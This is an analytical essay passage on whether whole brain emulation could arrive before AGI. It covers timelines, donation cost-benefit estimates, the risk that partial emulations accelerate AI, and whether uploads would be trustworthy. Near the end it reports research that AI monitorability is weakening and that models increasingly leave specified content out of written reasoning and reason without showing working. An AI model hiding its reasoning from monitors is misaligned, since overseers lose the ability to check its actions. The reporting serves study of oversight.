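It is too early to judge Dalrymple's deadline, but his choice of tools has held up well. He preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies, which many researchers now favour for large brains. He rejected both electron microscopy with a stain for fats and "neural dust", tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound. He also hoped AI could estimate the numbers that a scan leaves out, which is still the least developed part of the plan.

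A project on larval zebrafish is a better guide to the pace of progress than any of these forecasts. Schons reports that researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google began it in 2019 and have spent more than $10 million. After hundreds of attempts, they recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. They released the recordings as a benchmark in March 2025 and expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Recording and mapping a single fish will therefore have taken about seven years. The next fish should be much quicker and cheaper, but a human brain has almost a million times as many neurons.

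### AI progress over the same years

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

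A working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings, or 6.2 × 3.6 ≈ 22 months.

If the trend continued, models would complete year-long tasks half the time by autumn 2028, about when the workshop hoped for a low-fidelity emulation of a mouse brain. Such models would not necessarily be AGI, since they would still fail half the time and the tasks are largely in software, where a program can often check the answer. But models that can do a year of software work could also do much of the research that goes into the next models.

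Forecast timelines for AGI are similarly short. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median date of 2029, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast. He puts the chance of AGI within a decade at 80–90%. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but even a forecaster who expected AGI in 2036 would have little reason to expect emulation first. If Schons's late 2040s means 2048, a crash programme would have to save twelve years to beat AGI in 2036 and nineteen to beat it in 2029. It would also have to avoid the delays of 20 to 50 years that Schons considers possible.

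### Emulation after AGI

Emulation might still matter if it came soon enough after AGI. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines this possibility and is the most detailed case that emulation will be too late. It was posted on LessWrong by djbinder, who is almost certainly Damon Binder. The account's profile and Binder's contributor page at AI Frontiers both describe a researcher with a doctorate in physics who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at Open Philanthropy. Binder now holds a senior research post at Coefficient Giving, which is Open Philanthropy's new name.

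Binder is not a neuroscientist and relies mainly on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues. He says that the ideas are his own but that the AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, where many of the estimates come from. The appendices contain at least one large error. They give the width of a one-millimetre cube of brain, after it swells sixteenfold, as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6. The laboratory would therefore need room for about 27 litres of gel, not 27 cubic metres. The error does not change the timetable, but it is a reason to check the other figures.

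Binder expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten. He assumes that AI can trace neurons, write software and design experiments almost instantly, so that only the steps that depend on chemistry and living cells would still take much time. Researchers would learn the neurons' rules by experimenting on cells grown in dishes. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and they would need at least a second batch to test what they had learned from the first. They would then scan and emulate a mouse, compare the model with the animal's behaviour, and probably correct something and try again. Only after that would it make sense to scan a human brain, since scanning destroys it.

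| Step | If it goes well | If it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the neurons' rules | 3 months | 12 months |
| Validation on a mouse | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

Binder rounds the lower total to about six months and thinks more than a year is realistic, but in the memo's summary he writes of several years. A three-month scan would take about 64,000 fast expansion microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan, and nobody has built one yet. At Binder's prices, the parts alone would cost $3–6 billion.

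Binder doubts that a superintelligent AI would find a quicker method. A scan has to extract petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of information unique to one brain and spread throughout it. Methods that leave the brain alive are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep. X-ray methods can image preserved tissue without slicing it, but so far only in specks a few hundredths of a millimetre across. Binder admits that he has not looked very hard for alternatives. His argument is stronger against scanning a living person than against faster ways to image a dead brain.

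AI could also replace some of the slow cell cultures with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. Each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it would show the whole course of a change rather than only the end. Better algorithms could reduce the cost enormously. Researchers would still want to check the results against at least one batch of real neurons.

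The upper total may be too low for an emulation that people intend to trust. Testers cannot find out in a few weeks what faulty learning rules would do to a copied mind over a year, unless the emulation runs much faster than a living brain. Binder notes that a careful team might also want to validate the method on monkeys.

Even seven months is a long time by the standards of current AI. At METR's rate of doubling, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in a year. In an August 2026 article for AI Frontiers, Binder argues that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Such an economy could help with the scan by building microscopes quickly, but it would not make neurons mature faster. By the time the first emulated person was ready to give advice, others might already have made many of the important decisions about AI.

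### What $100 million would buy now

If most of the remaining delay comes after AGI, a donor could try to shorten it in advance. Binder estimates how many months a $100 million donation would save under four possible AGI dates. For each date, he guesses how much the rest of the field will spend before AGI and how many months that spending and the donation will save together. He then credits the donation with its share of those months.

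| AGI arrives in | Other spending before AGI | Donation's share of the total | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

If AGI arrives later, the field has more time to produce something useful, but the donation is a smaller part of the effort, so the time saved stays near 0.3 months, or nine days. The estimate is small because Binder expects AI to redo most of the earlier work better and faster. He also thinks the most useful preparation, learning the rules by which synapses change, is the least likely to succeed without very capable AI.

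Nine days would make no difference if AI development continued at full speed. Binder therefore considers a world in which AGI already exists and governments have agreed to a moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Scientists could use the existing AGI systems to build emulations, but the moratorium might collapse before they finished.

Suppose that the moratorium has the same small chance h of collapsing in any month, and that emulation takes T months. The chance that it lasts until month T is e^(−hT). If the donation saves Δ months, it makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those last Δ months. For a small Δ, the probability of this is about

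V = hΔ × e^(−hT).

V is small for a very stable moratorium, because emulation will arrive in time anyway, and for a very fragile one, because it will arrive too late anyway. It is highest when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the work takes. Then

V = Δ ÷ (eT) = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

This is the best case, and Binder uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure. He assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and, if so, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a moratorium. In that world, he assumes that having emulations before the moratorium collapses would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The benefit of the $100 million is therefore

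0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. Scaled up, $1 billion spent at this rate would reduce the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Binder considers that poor value. He is more favourable to a first $10 million, which he estimates would save half as much time for a tenth of the money.

### How reliable are the inputs?

The moratorium formula is the soundest part of the estimate because its result does not depend heavily on how stable the agreement is. V would be 0.4% if the moratorium lasted five years on average and 0.2% if it lasted three months, and Binder's 0.3% lies between them. A real agreement might have a fixed expiry date, in which case nine days could decide the outcome or make no difference, but nobody can plan for that.

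The 0.3 months is much less certain, because Binder offers no calculation for it. It could be higher. He estimates that $100 million would buy a million measurements of neurons in dishes in about a year, which might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rules. In that case the donation could pay for the experiments that he expects to take three to twelve months after AGI. If it saved three months, V would reach about 9% in the best case.

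Nobody knows how likely that is, because no one has learned the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the number needed could be a hundred million. A one-in-ten chance of saving three months gives an expected saving of 0.3 months, which is Binder's figure, while a one-in-three chance gives one month. An inexpensive pilot study on one type of neuron would improve this estimate more than further argument.

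The remaining probabilities are also guesses, and errors in them multiply. Tripling the time saved, the chance of a useful moratorium and the benefit in that world would make the final figure 27 times higher, while cutting each to a third would make it 27 times lower. Binder calls the model deliberately stylised, and it is more useful for identifying what a donor has to believe than for estimating the final figure.

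He also treats the moratorium as independent of emulation research. Governments might agree to a pause, or extend one, more readily if they could see a use for the time. A mouse emulation that learned and remembered would be some evidence of that use. But governments would have many other reasons for or against a pause, and a mouse emulation would probably have little influence on their decision.

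### Faster neuroscience, larger budgets and a slowdown

People who still hope that emulation can arrive in time point out that AI is also speeding up neuroscience. Software already does much of the neuron tracing, and participants in the 2024 workshop thought that AI research tools could shorten their timelines considerably. Schons agrees that AI will help a great deal with some parts of the work, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve living tissue.

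A simple calculation shows what is at stake in this disagreement. If AI does a share p of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k).

If 60% of the work is analysis and AI does it a hundred times faster, the whole project would go about 2.5 times as fast, and the 22 years from 2026 to 2048 would shrink to nine. A human emulation would then arrive in about 2035, still later than many people expect AGI. Even infinitely fast analysis would barely change the result, because the other 40% of the work would still take almost nine years. AI research has fewer slow physical steps, such as growing cells, so the same tools will probably speed it up more than emulation research.

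Nobody has yet tried emulation with a very large budget. Binder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $1 billion would equal decades of funding at the current rate. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs has compared the effort needed to the Apollo missions and the Manhattan Project. Schons imagines a "Brain Fab", a single facility with its own microscopes, animals and computers, which would replace scattered laboratory projects with something closer to a production line. The zebrafish project suggests that this could work well, since much of its cost came from attempts that a permanent team would not have to repeat.

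Binder replies that such a small field could not spend $1 billion quickly. It would first have to recruit and train people and build laboratories, so he expects almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away. He accepts that spending on the scale of AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but thinks it very unlikely before AGI. He is probably right about that. The case for a large budget is also weaker while nobody has emulated a fly brain well, because even with more money, engineers would not know which molecules to record. A budget of $100 million for emulating small brains would be easier to spend sensibly, and the results would help donors decide whether to fund anything larger.

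A negotiated slowdown could make more difference than either of these, but much depends on when it begins. If it began before AGI, researchers would have to do most of the work themselves. Suppose they needed twenty years and the agreement lasted five years on average. With the constant risk of collapse that Binder assumes, the agreement would last long enough only about 2% of the time. If the slowdown began after AGI, when the work might take a year, the figure would be about 82%.

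Emulation is much more likely to arrive in time with the later pause, but governments would have to stop companies from improving systems that were already as capable as people and extremely profitable. They would also have to trust those systems to help with the science, although doubts about trusting them would be the main reason for the pause. An earlier pause avoids that problem and could be shorter if narrower AI tools sped up the laboratory work. In the example above, where emulation is possible by about 2035, governments would have to delay AGI from 2029 by at least six years and let neuroscientists keep using the AI tools that made emulation possible that soon.

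## Whether the research would speed up unsafe AI

A pause would give emulation researchers more time, but their findings could help other people build AGI sooner. AI developers want to know how a brain forms new memories without losing old ones and how it runs on about 20 watts, and researchers would have to learn both to emulate a person.

Supporters of emulation have acknowledged this danger. After the 2023 workshop, Foresight Institute wrote that progress in understanding human cognition "might fast-track AI progress", and that some neurotechnology could lead to the rapid creation of non-human intelligence. One unfunded project from the workshop would have spent $50,000 on finding the simplest organism worth uploading. According to its summary, the results would guide later work on emulation and on "the advancement of artificial superintelligence".

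The table of risks that participants drew up in 2024 is more specific. According to Rao, it includes the risk that research on brain-like AGI could bring unaligned AGI sooner, and it mentions an "exfohazard", meaning information that becomes dangerous once it spreads beyond its discoverers. The risks listed for high-fidelity emulation include the possibility that even a partly complete emulation might influence AGI development.

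One example is a model, presented at both meetings, in which Dmitri Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation treats each neuron as a small feedback controller. The neuron learns from local information, without the error signals that AI developers send backwards through a network in training. Emulation researchers could use his model for every neuron in a connectome. But he called it a "foundational building block of neural networks" in the title of his 2024 talk, and if it works, AI companies could use it too.

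### Why partial success could be worse than failure

The fullest account of the danger is a 2026 essay by a critic who considers emulation research harmful by default because of what researchers would produce on the way to emulation. The critic does not object to emulation itself, and thinks an uploaded person would be a risk worth taking, given the danger from AGI.

A partial brain emulation is a model of some of the brain mechanisms that produce intelligence, short of a whole person. It need not speak or think. By the critic's definition, a simulation of one neuron that stayed accurate over long periods would count. The argument runs as follows:

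1. Researchers cannot reach whole brain emulation in one leap. Some brain mechanisms are fast, common and easy to record, while others are slow, rare or deep inside the brain, so scientists will learn to model them at different times.
2. A project that gets far towards a whole emulation will therefore produce partial ones first.
3. AI developers will adopt any partial emulation that makes their systems more capable. They have the staff and computers to do so, and finding uses for such ideas is their job.
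4. Most emulation projects will stall before they reproduce a whole person.
5. The likely result is therefore faster AGI, with no emulated person to help control it.

The critic suggests that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad for the world. This argument assumes that partial progress produces data, as it has in connectomics so far. Biologists mapped a worm's nervous system in 1986 and a fly's brain in 2024, and published maps of pieces of mouse and human cortex before mapping a whole mammalian brain. The assumption could in principle be wrong, for example if engineers spent 95% of the effort building a scanner that produced no data until it was finished.

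A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Let q be the chance that a project produces a useful partial emulation, and p the smaller chance that it goes on to finish a whole one. If a finished emulation brings benefit B and a partial one does harm H, the expected value of the project is

pB − qH,

which is positive only if p/q is greater than H/B. The ratio p/q is the chance of finishing once a partial emulation works. If the benefit is five times the harm, that chance must be better than one in five. The critic gives no figures but clearly expects the chance to be low. A humane emulation needs a great many mechanisms to be right at once, whereas an AI developer can profit from a single one.

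The critic sees the same pattern in AI safety research, where people trying to make AGI safe have had to study what makes it work. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback as a step towards alignment, and it also made language models much better products.

The critic worries less about ordinary neuroscience, because most neuroscientists are not trying to reproduce intelligence. The critic also allows that connectomics may be an exception, as Byrnes argues. But research is hard to judge by its purpose, since a brain map made to study Alzheimer's disease is as useful to an AI company as the same map made for emulation.

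In a reply to the essay, a defender of connectomics questioned whether developers could use a partial emulation that nobody understood. Even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the original machine. A piece of cortex copied cell by cell might be similarly slow, so developers would want it only after someone had worked out its algorithm. This makes the third step less certain. However, emulation researchers also need their models to run at a reasonable speed, so they have a reason to look for the algorithm themselves.

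The two also disagree about strategy. The defender would accept a small risk of faster AI in exchange for a good chance of learning something important about alignment. The critic wants to delay AGI for as long as possible. The critic grants that some of this research may be worth the risk, but does not trust funders to recognise which, and thinks they should fund other work instead.

### Secrecy, copying and leaving out learning

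Emulation researchers could try to keep partial results from AI developers by working in one large, secret project. The critic doubts that they could keep the secret until they had a whole emulation. Staff change jobs and take what they know with them, and the mere news that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. The field is also far from secret now. Foresight publishes recordings of its workshop talks, and Google, a leading AI developer, built the tracing system PATHFINDER and helped map the male fly's brain.

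A team might instead try to copy a brain without understanding it. It would still learn how the brain's parts work, because it would have to test its methods on small circuits and fit models to individual neurons. A scanner that recorded every atom would let the team skip these steps and, if the copy failed, destroy its work without having learned anything dangerous, but no such scanner exists. The team could also copy a piece of cortex before it could copy a whole brain, and AI developers might then train that piece for their own purposes.

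A third possibility is to leave plasticity out of the emulation, since the brain's ways of learning may be what AI developers most want. But an emulation that cannot learn would soon stop being useful. The critic guesses that a person who worked for only one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. That guess now seems to overrate the emulation, since METR finds that current models can complete some tasks that take skilled people a day or more.

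This creates a dilemma for funders. Binder regards the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty in emulation. A project would therefore have to learn these rules to succeed, but they are also among the discoveries the critic has most reason to fear.

The critic, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, lists several conditions that could reverse the conclusion. Emulation might be easy enough to achieve without passing through useful intermediate stages. A model without plasticity might be more valuable than it seems, or AI developers might find partial emulations hard to exploit. Or a company might already have discovered the brain's main algorithms but not yet turned them into dangerous AI. In that case, an emulation project would have little left to leak, and racing to finish it might make sense. This last condition would be hard to act on, because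 a company with such a discovery would have a strong reason to hide it.

### Binder's estimate

Binder thinks the effect on AI would be negligible. An appendix to his memo estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress, about 3%, by the donation's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience, about 7%:

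0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days.

The appendix labels the 0.8 days as a gain per year of AI timeline, but by its own reasoning this is the total effect of spending $100 million once. If AGI is further away, there is more AI progress for neuroscience to influence, but the donation is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then, so the two effects cancel. A funder would have to spend $100 million every year to gain 0.8 days a year.

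The last row below applies the same method to a programme of $500 million.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI comes sooner, for $100 million | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |
| AGI comes sooner, for $500 million | 0.9 days | 4 days | 18 days |

The second row assumes the world spends $1–2 billion a year on neuroscience relevant to AI. Zanichelli and colleagues put spending on all basic neuroscience at about $500 million a year. With their figure, $100 million would be 20% of the total and would bring AGI forward by about two days.

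Binder also considers a different kind of influence. AI might get stuck for lack of one important idea that researchers could find most quickly in the brain. He supposes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years, and considers this generous. At $1.5 billion a year, a $500 million programme would be one-thirtieth of a decade's spending. Its chance of making the discovery would be about 0.7%, and the expected effect

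0.2 × (1 ÷ 30) × 5 years ≈ 12 days.

These are short periods, but Binder's estimate of the benefit of $100 million, three chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe, is very small too. Suppose that every extra year before AGI lowers the chance of a catastrophe by r, because people have longer to prepare. Losing 0.0021 years then costs 0.0021r, which cancels the benefit when

r = 0.000003 ÷ 0.0021 ≈ 0.0014,

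or 0.14 percentage points. Anyone who thinks a year of preparation is worth more than that should conclude from Binder's own figures that the donation would make the world slightly less safe. Binder does not make this comparison. It inherits all the guesswork in his estimates and leaves out any benefit to medicine, but it means that a funder cannot dismiss the speed-up just because it is small.

The critic and Binder disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Binder asks what an average dollar of neuroscience has done for AI, while the critic asks what would happen if a project came close to succeeding. Such a project would not be average, because it would be looking for the mechanisms that make people intelligent. If its chance of making the five-year discovery were 10% instead of 0.7%, AGI would come six months sooner on average. Binder does not expect any project to get that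 close before AGI. If he is right, the critic's argument matters little in practice, but emulation will not arrive in time to help either.

### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Binder bases his 3% figure partly on the history of AI. His appendix sorts 20 advances by how much they owed to neuroscience. He finds a strong influence on only two: the original idea of a neural network, which he dates to 1958, and the convolutional network of 1989, which processes images in layers. He finds a weak connection for five more and none for the other 13, which include backpropagation (the standard method of training networks), the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

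Zador and colleagues, by contrast, open their 2026 roadmap by saying that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". Their best example is the convolutional network. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes images in stages, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on that plan, and Yann LeCun later made it practical. Even here, engineers departed from biology by making the network apply exactly the same connection strengths at every point of an image, which a brain has no obvious way to do.

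Zador and colleagues' other examples are weaker. One is Wolfram Schultz's finding that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, which are also central to a method of reinforcement learning. But Richard Sutton published that method in 1988, about nine years before the finding, and Zador and colleagues acknowledge that the AI work was independent. They also trace the attention mechanism in transformers to the way the cortex concentrates on relevant inputs. The two are similar, but engineers could easily have had the idea without looking to the cortex.

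Zador and colleagues also credit academic research with major architectures such as the convolutional network and the transformer, but LeCun developed his network at Bell Labs, and a team mostly at Google introduced the transformer. The roadmap is partly an appeal for research funding, so its writers have a reason to emphasise academia and neuroscience.

If a strong influence counts as one point and a weak one as half a point, neuroscience scores 22.5% across Binder's whole list but only 8% for the 13 advances since 2011. If its influence on attention is counted as strong, the second figure rises to about 12%. The choice of advances is subjective, but only a very different list would show that recent AI depends heavily on neuroscience.

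Binder also argues that if neuroscience contributed much more to AI than its 2% share of spending, AI companies would be making an expensive mistake by not funding it. Companies and governments spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and, by the estimate he uses here, $2–4 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation. This is weaker evidence than the history, because companies often neglect basic research that could also benefit their rivals.

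The critic accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood so far. Zador and colleagues offer another explanation, that useful findings can go unused for years because the people who could build them into AI do not understand them. They propose fellowships that would place AI researchers in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years and then help them bring ideas back to AI. AI agents that can read papers and write code might do the same job more cheaply. Either would make the past rate at which neuroscience influenced AI a poor guide to the future rate.

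If neuroscience has little effect on AI, the danger of spillover is small, but neuroscience is also less likely to make AI safe. Supporters of emulation who cite this history therefore need a reason to expect safety ideas to transfer more readily than ideas about learning. Byrnes offers one for reward functions, but most of the field's other proposals lack one.

### Flourish

At least one company is now looking to the brain for AI ideas on a large scale. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025. The company has reportedly raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

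Deutscher took the figures from Wired. Five weeks earlier, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) had described talks at the same valuation and named Google Ventures and Lux Capital as major investors. This supports Wired's account, though Bloomberg did not give the amount raised. Reardon is also a venture partner at Lux, so Lux's investment is weaker evidence of what outsiders think of the company.

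Flourish wants to cut AI models' power use by more than a factor of ten. It is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, which are groups of neurons thought to be important for processing information. One of the company's neuroscientists, quoted by the critic, wants data at several scales to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it hopes to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices.

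The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* notes that Flourish has no product, so its funding shows only that investors believe in the idea. The company still strengthens the third step of the critic's argument. It uses the same instruments as emulation researchers and wants to solve one of the same problems, because a model that learns continuously needs something like plasticity. If emulation researchers found a cheaper way to map cortex or worked out how a type of synapse learns, Flourish could use the result immediately.

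Flourish also makes it harder to blame emulation researchers if unsafe AI arrives sooner. The company has raised about twenty times what Binder estimates is now spent on emulation each year. If the brain holds a valuable algorithm that scientists can find with this equipment, Flourish may find it without the emulation researchers' help. The critic replies that a small group pursuing an unpopular goal can make discoveries that a rich company misses. This is possible, but each emulation project is likely to make less difference as companies spend more on the search.

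### The National Science Foundation workshop

Governments may also pay for partial emulations as a source of new AI. The roadmap by Zador and colleagues grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. It lists three weaknesses in current AI: it performs poorly in the physical world, it does not learn from experience after release, and it uses too much data and energy. Training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain for about 285,000 years.

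To address all three, Zador and colleagues want to build digital twins from connectomes and connect them to realistic bodies. They think a coarse model of the mouse brain is feasible within five years, a primate model within ten, and a working model of the human brain within twenty, about when Schons expects a first human emulation. They hope the human model will reveal "architectural principles that cannot currently be derived from first principles". The critic worries that AI developers will take partial emulations that other people built for another purpose, but under this plan, providing ideas for AI would be one of the purposes.

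Parts of the plan could make AI safer. Zador and colleagues want systems that can estimate their own uncertainty, and robots whose lowest layers follow reflex-like rules that engineers can prove safe. Other parts, such as several memory systems that learn at different speeds, would mainly make AI more capable. Their short passage on ethics and safety covers physical harm, the manipulation of users and the difficulty of certifying systems that keep learning, but not whether success would bring dangerous AGI sooner.

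### Rapid progress without brain data

AI developers have made their recent progress with almost no brain data. If the same methods lead to AGI within a few years, the objection that brain research would speed up unsafe AI is weaker. Flourish's five-year timeline ends in 2031, two years after Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. Most partial emulations would come even later, too late to speed up AI development much, but a whole emulation would also come too late to help make AI safe.

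If progress with current methods stalls, an idea from the brain could restart it, so partial emulations would be much more dangerous. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a stall and Binder's five-year discovery matters only if one happens. His overall 20% would then require a 50% chance per decade of the discovery during a stall. In that case, a $500 million programme would bring AGI forward by about 30 days on average, compared with 12 in the earlier calculation. A long stall would also give emulation its best chance of arriving before AGI. The spillover objection is therefore strongest in the same circumstances as the case for emulation, so supporters cannot answer it by assuming that AGI will take a long time.

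Some findings about the brain would still matter even if AI progressed quickly. If Flourish cut the power needed to run a model to a tenth, developers could run ten times as many copies on the same electricity supply, even if the models were no cleverer. Continuous learning could also make AI harder to control. Developers now test a model before they release it, and its internal connections usually stay fixed after that. A model that kept learning on millions of personal devices could change in ways that tests before release would not have revealed.

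## Whether an emulated person would be trustworthy and affordable

Even if scientists emulated a person in time, and no company had already turned their discoveries into dangerous AI, the comparative-safety case would still depend on the emulated person being trustworthy and affordable to employ. According to Rao, the group drafting a new emulation roadmap at the 2024 workshop thought emulation could produce beings that had superhuman abilities and were "aligned by default".

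### Small errors in the copy

Whether an emulated person would be trustworthy depends on how accurate the copy is, because small chemical changes can alter how people think. Binder's examples include antidepressants and benzodiazepines. Doctors prescribe benzodiazepines for anxiety, and they make it harder to form memories. Lack of sleep does too, through mechanisms that involve protein production. Hormones and stress also affect learning. All of these can act without first rewiring the brain, so a model with a perfect map of someone's wiring could still behave like a different person if its builders got the chemistry wrong.

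Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain that COMT, the enzyme in Binder's earlier example, breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and that people with one common version of its gene tend to have better working memory. Studies of more than 200,000 people have linked hundreds of places in the genome to scores on intelligence tests. Each has a tiny effect, and Linssen and Koene think that small errors in an emulation could likewise add up. But these results concern memory and intelligence, and nobody has measured how large an error it would take to make an honest person dishonest.

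Errors in the rules of plasticity are especially worrying because they can compound. Suppose a model strengthens an active synapse by 1% too much each time. After 100 rounds the synapse is

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7

times as strong as it should be. Living brains have mechanisms that pull synapses back into their normal range, so the error might not grow this fast, but an emulation would need accurate versions of those mechanisms as well.

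Other errors would come from saving money. A computer advances a simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they should not. Halving the step typically doubles the computation. Tracing software that misses synapses could erase or distort memories, and running the software for longer brings smaller and smaller improvements. Linssen and Koene expect operators to settle these trade-offs differently, and worry that cheap emulations could suffer from mental disorders unknown in nature.

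Binder warns that an upload might be "effectively drunk or insane". That would be easy to notice, so a copy who remembered her childhood and did her job well, but cared slightly less about other people, would be more dangerous. The critic who considers emulation research harmful by default doubts that competence and decency are so closely linked that builders must reproduce both or neither.

Linssen and Koene would compare a person's results before and after uploading on a wide range of tests, including planning, language, social understanding and personal memories. The results should match, so a dyslexic person should remain dyslexic. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. One difficulty is that they expect the drastic experience of uploading to change the person's needs, desires and goals. If her answers change, testers cannot easily tell whether the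 copy is faulty or she is reacting sensibly to the loss of her body. Linssen and Koene suggest testing her immediately after the upload, which would reduce this confusion but miss any fault in plasticity that takes weeks to show.

### A copy that cannot learn

Builders could prevent such drift by leaving plasticity out, but Binder expects that the emulation would then behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. Brief changes in her synapses might hold a thought for a few seconds, but nothing would store it after that.

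Operators might restart an emulated person from the same saved state for every task. She would be equally trustworthy each time and could leave notes for her next run. But people read about 250 words a minute, so if each run lasted a minute, reading one page of notes would take the whole run. In that time she could perhaps check a short answer, but not judge a research plan.

### What a perfect copy might become

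Mineault and colleagues rejected copying a person as a general solution because even a perfect copy would have ordinary human failings. An emulated person would also be in a situation no human has faced. They could edit their own mind, and might accidentally damage their values while trying to become cleverer. If the edits worked, the person might become powerful enough to be corrupted by that power. They would also be cut off from ordinary human life, with no body and perhaps a family who thought of them as dead.

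The critic accepts these dangers but still thinks a real emulation would be worth the risk if its operators took precautions, because the alternative is unaligned AGI. Binder doubts that even a perfect copy would remain trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. Neither has direct evidence, because even a person's long record of honesty comes from a time when she could not rewrite her own mind.

A population's values can also change even if no individual's values do. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou used evolutionary theory to explain how. She compared emulations to replicators, things that make copies of themselves, and asked which of them natural selection would act on, who would benefit in the long run, and who would adapt. The fittest would benefit, and the environment would determine which were fittest.

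Suppose that one emulation in a thousand is willing to skip safety checks to get more work done, and that customers therefore order 10% more copies of this kind in each round of copying. It makes up half the population after n rounds, where

1.1ⁿ = 999, so n ≈ 72.

If operators made new copies every week, this would take less than a year and a half. Starting with one trustworthy person would not solve the problem, because her copies would have different experiences and might edit themselves differently.

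Robin Hanson's forecast gives a reason to expect such selection. According to Foresight Institute, he told the 2023 workshop that most emulations would be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. Employers would choose people for their output, so they would make fewer copies of a scrupulous worker who produced less.

Avramidou proposed shaping the environment so that selection favours good behaviour. She wanted people to consider what incentives emulations would have to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans, and how humans could benefit as a result. For example, a government might license computers only to emulations whose work had passed an independent review. If this gave careful emulations the 10% advantage, careless ones would dwindle.

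The proposal is sensible, but it implies that values copied from a human brain would not be enough to keep emulations safe. Someone would have to write the rules and keep enforcing them on emulated people who might think faster than the inspectors. Selection would also reward emulations for appearing cooperative. Operators in a country without such rules could grow faster than those that followed them.

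### Inspecting people and inspecting AI

Binder questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system. He argues that people can see much more of what happens inside language models, and that by the time an emulation exists, they will have spent far more effort on designing, aligning and testing AI.

The first part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because an emulation would also be software. Linssen and Koene note that its operators could easily record the activity of the whole brain, and that outsiders might use the recordings to read a person's memories and thoughts. However, nobody can yet decode the meaning of neural spikes in general, so researchers would have full access to an emulation but only a limited understanding of it, as with an AI system.

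They do have one advantage with language models, which often write out their reasoning before they act. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models before their release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers commonly have one model monitor another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

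In May 2026, AISI published a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how AI oversight might deteriorate, which it summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

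*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. The report adds that recent models were better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

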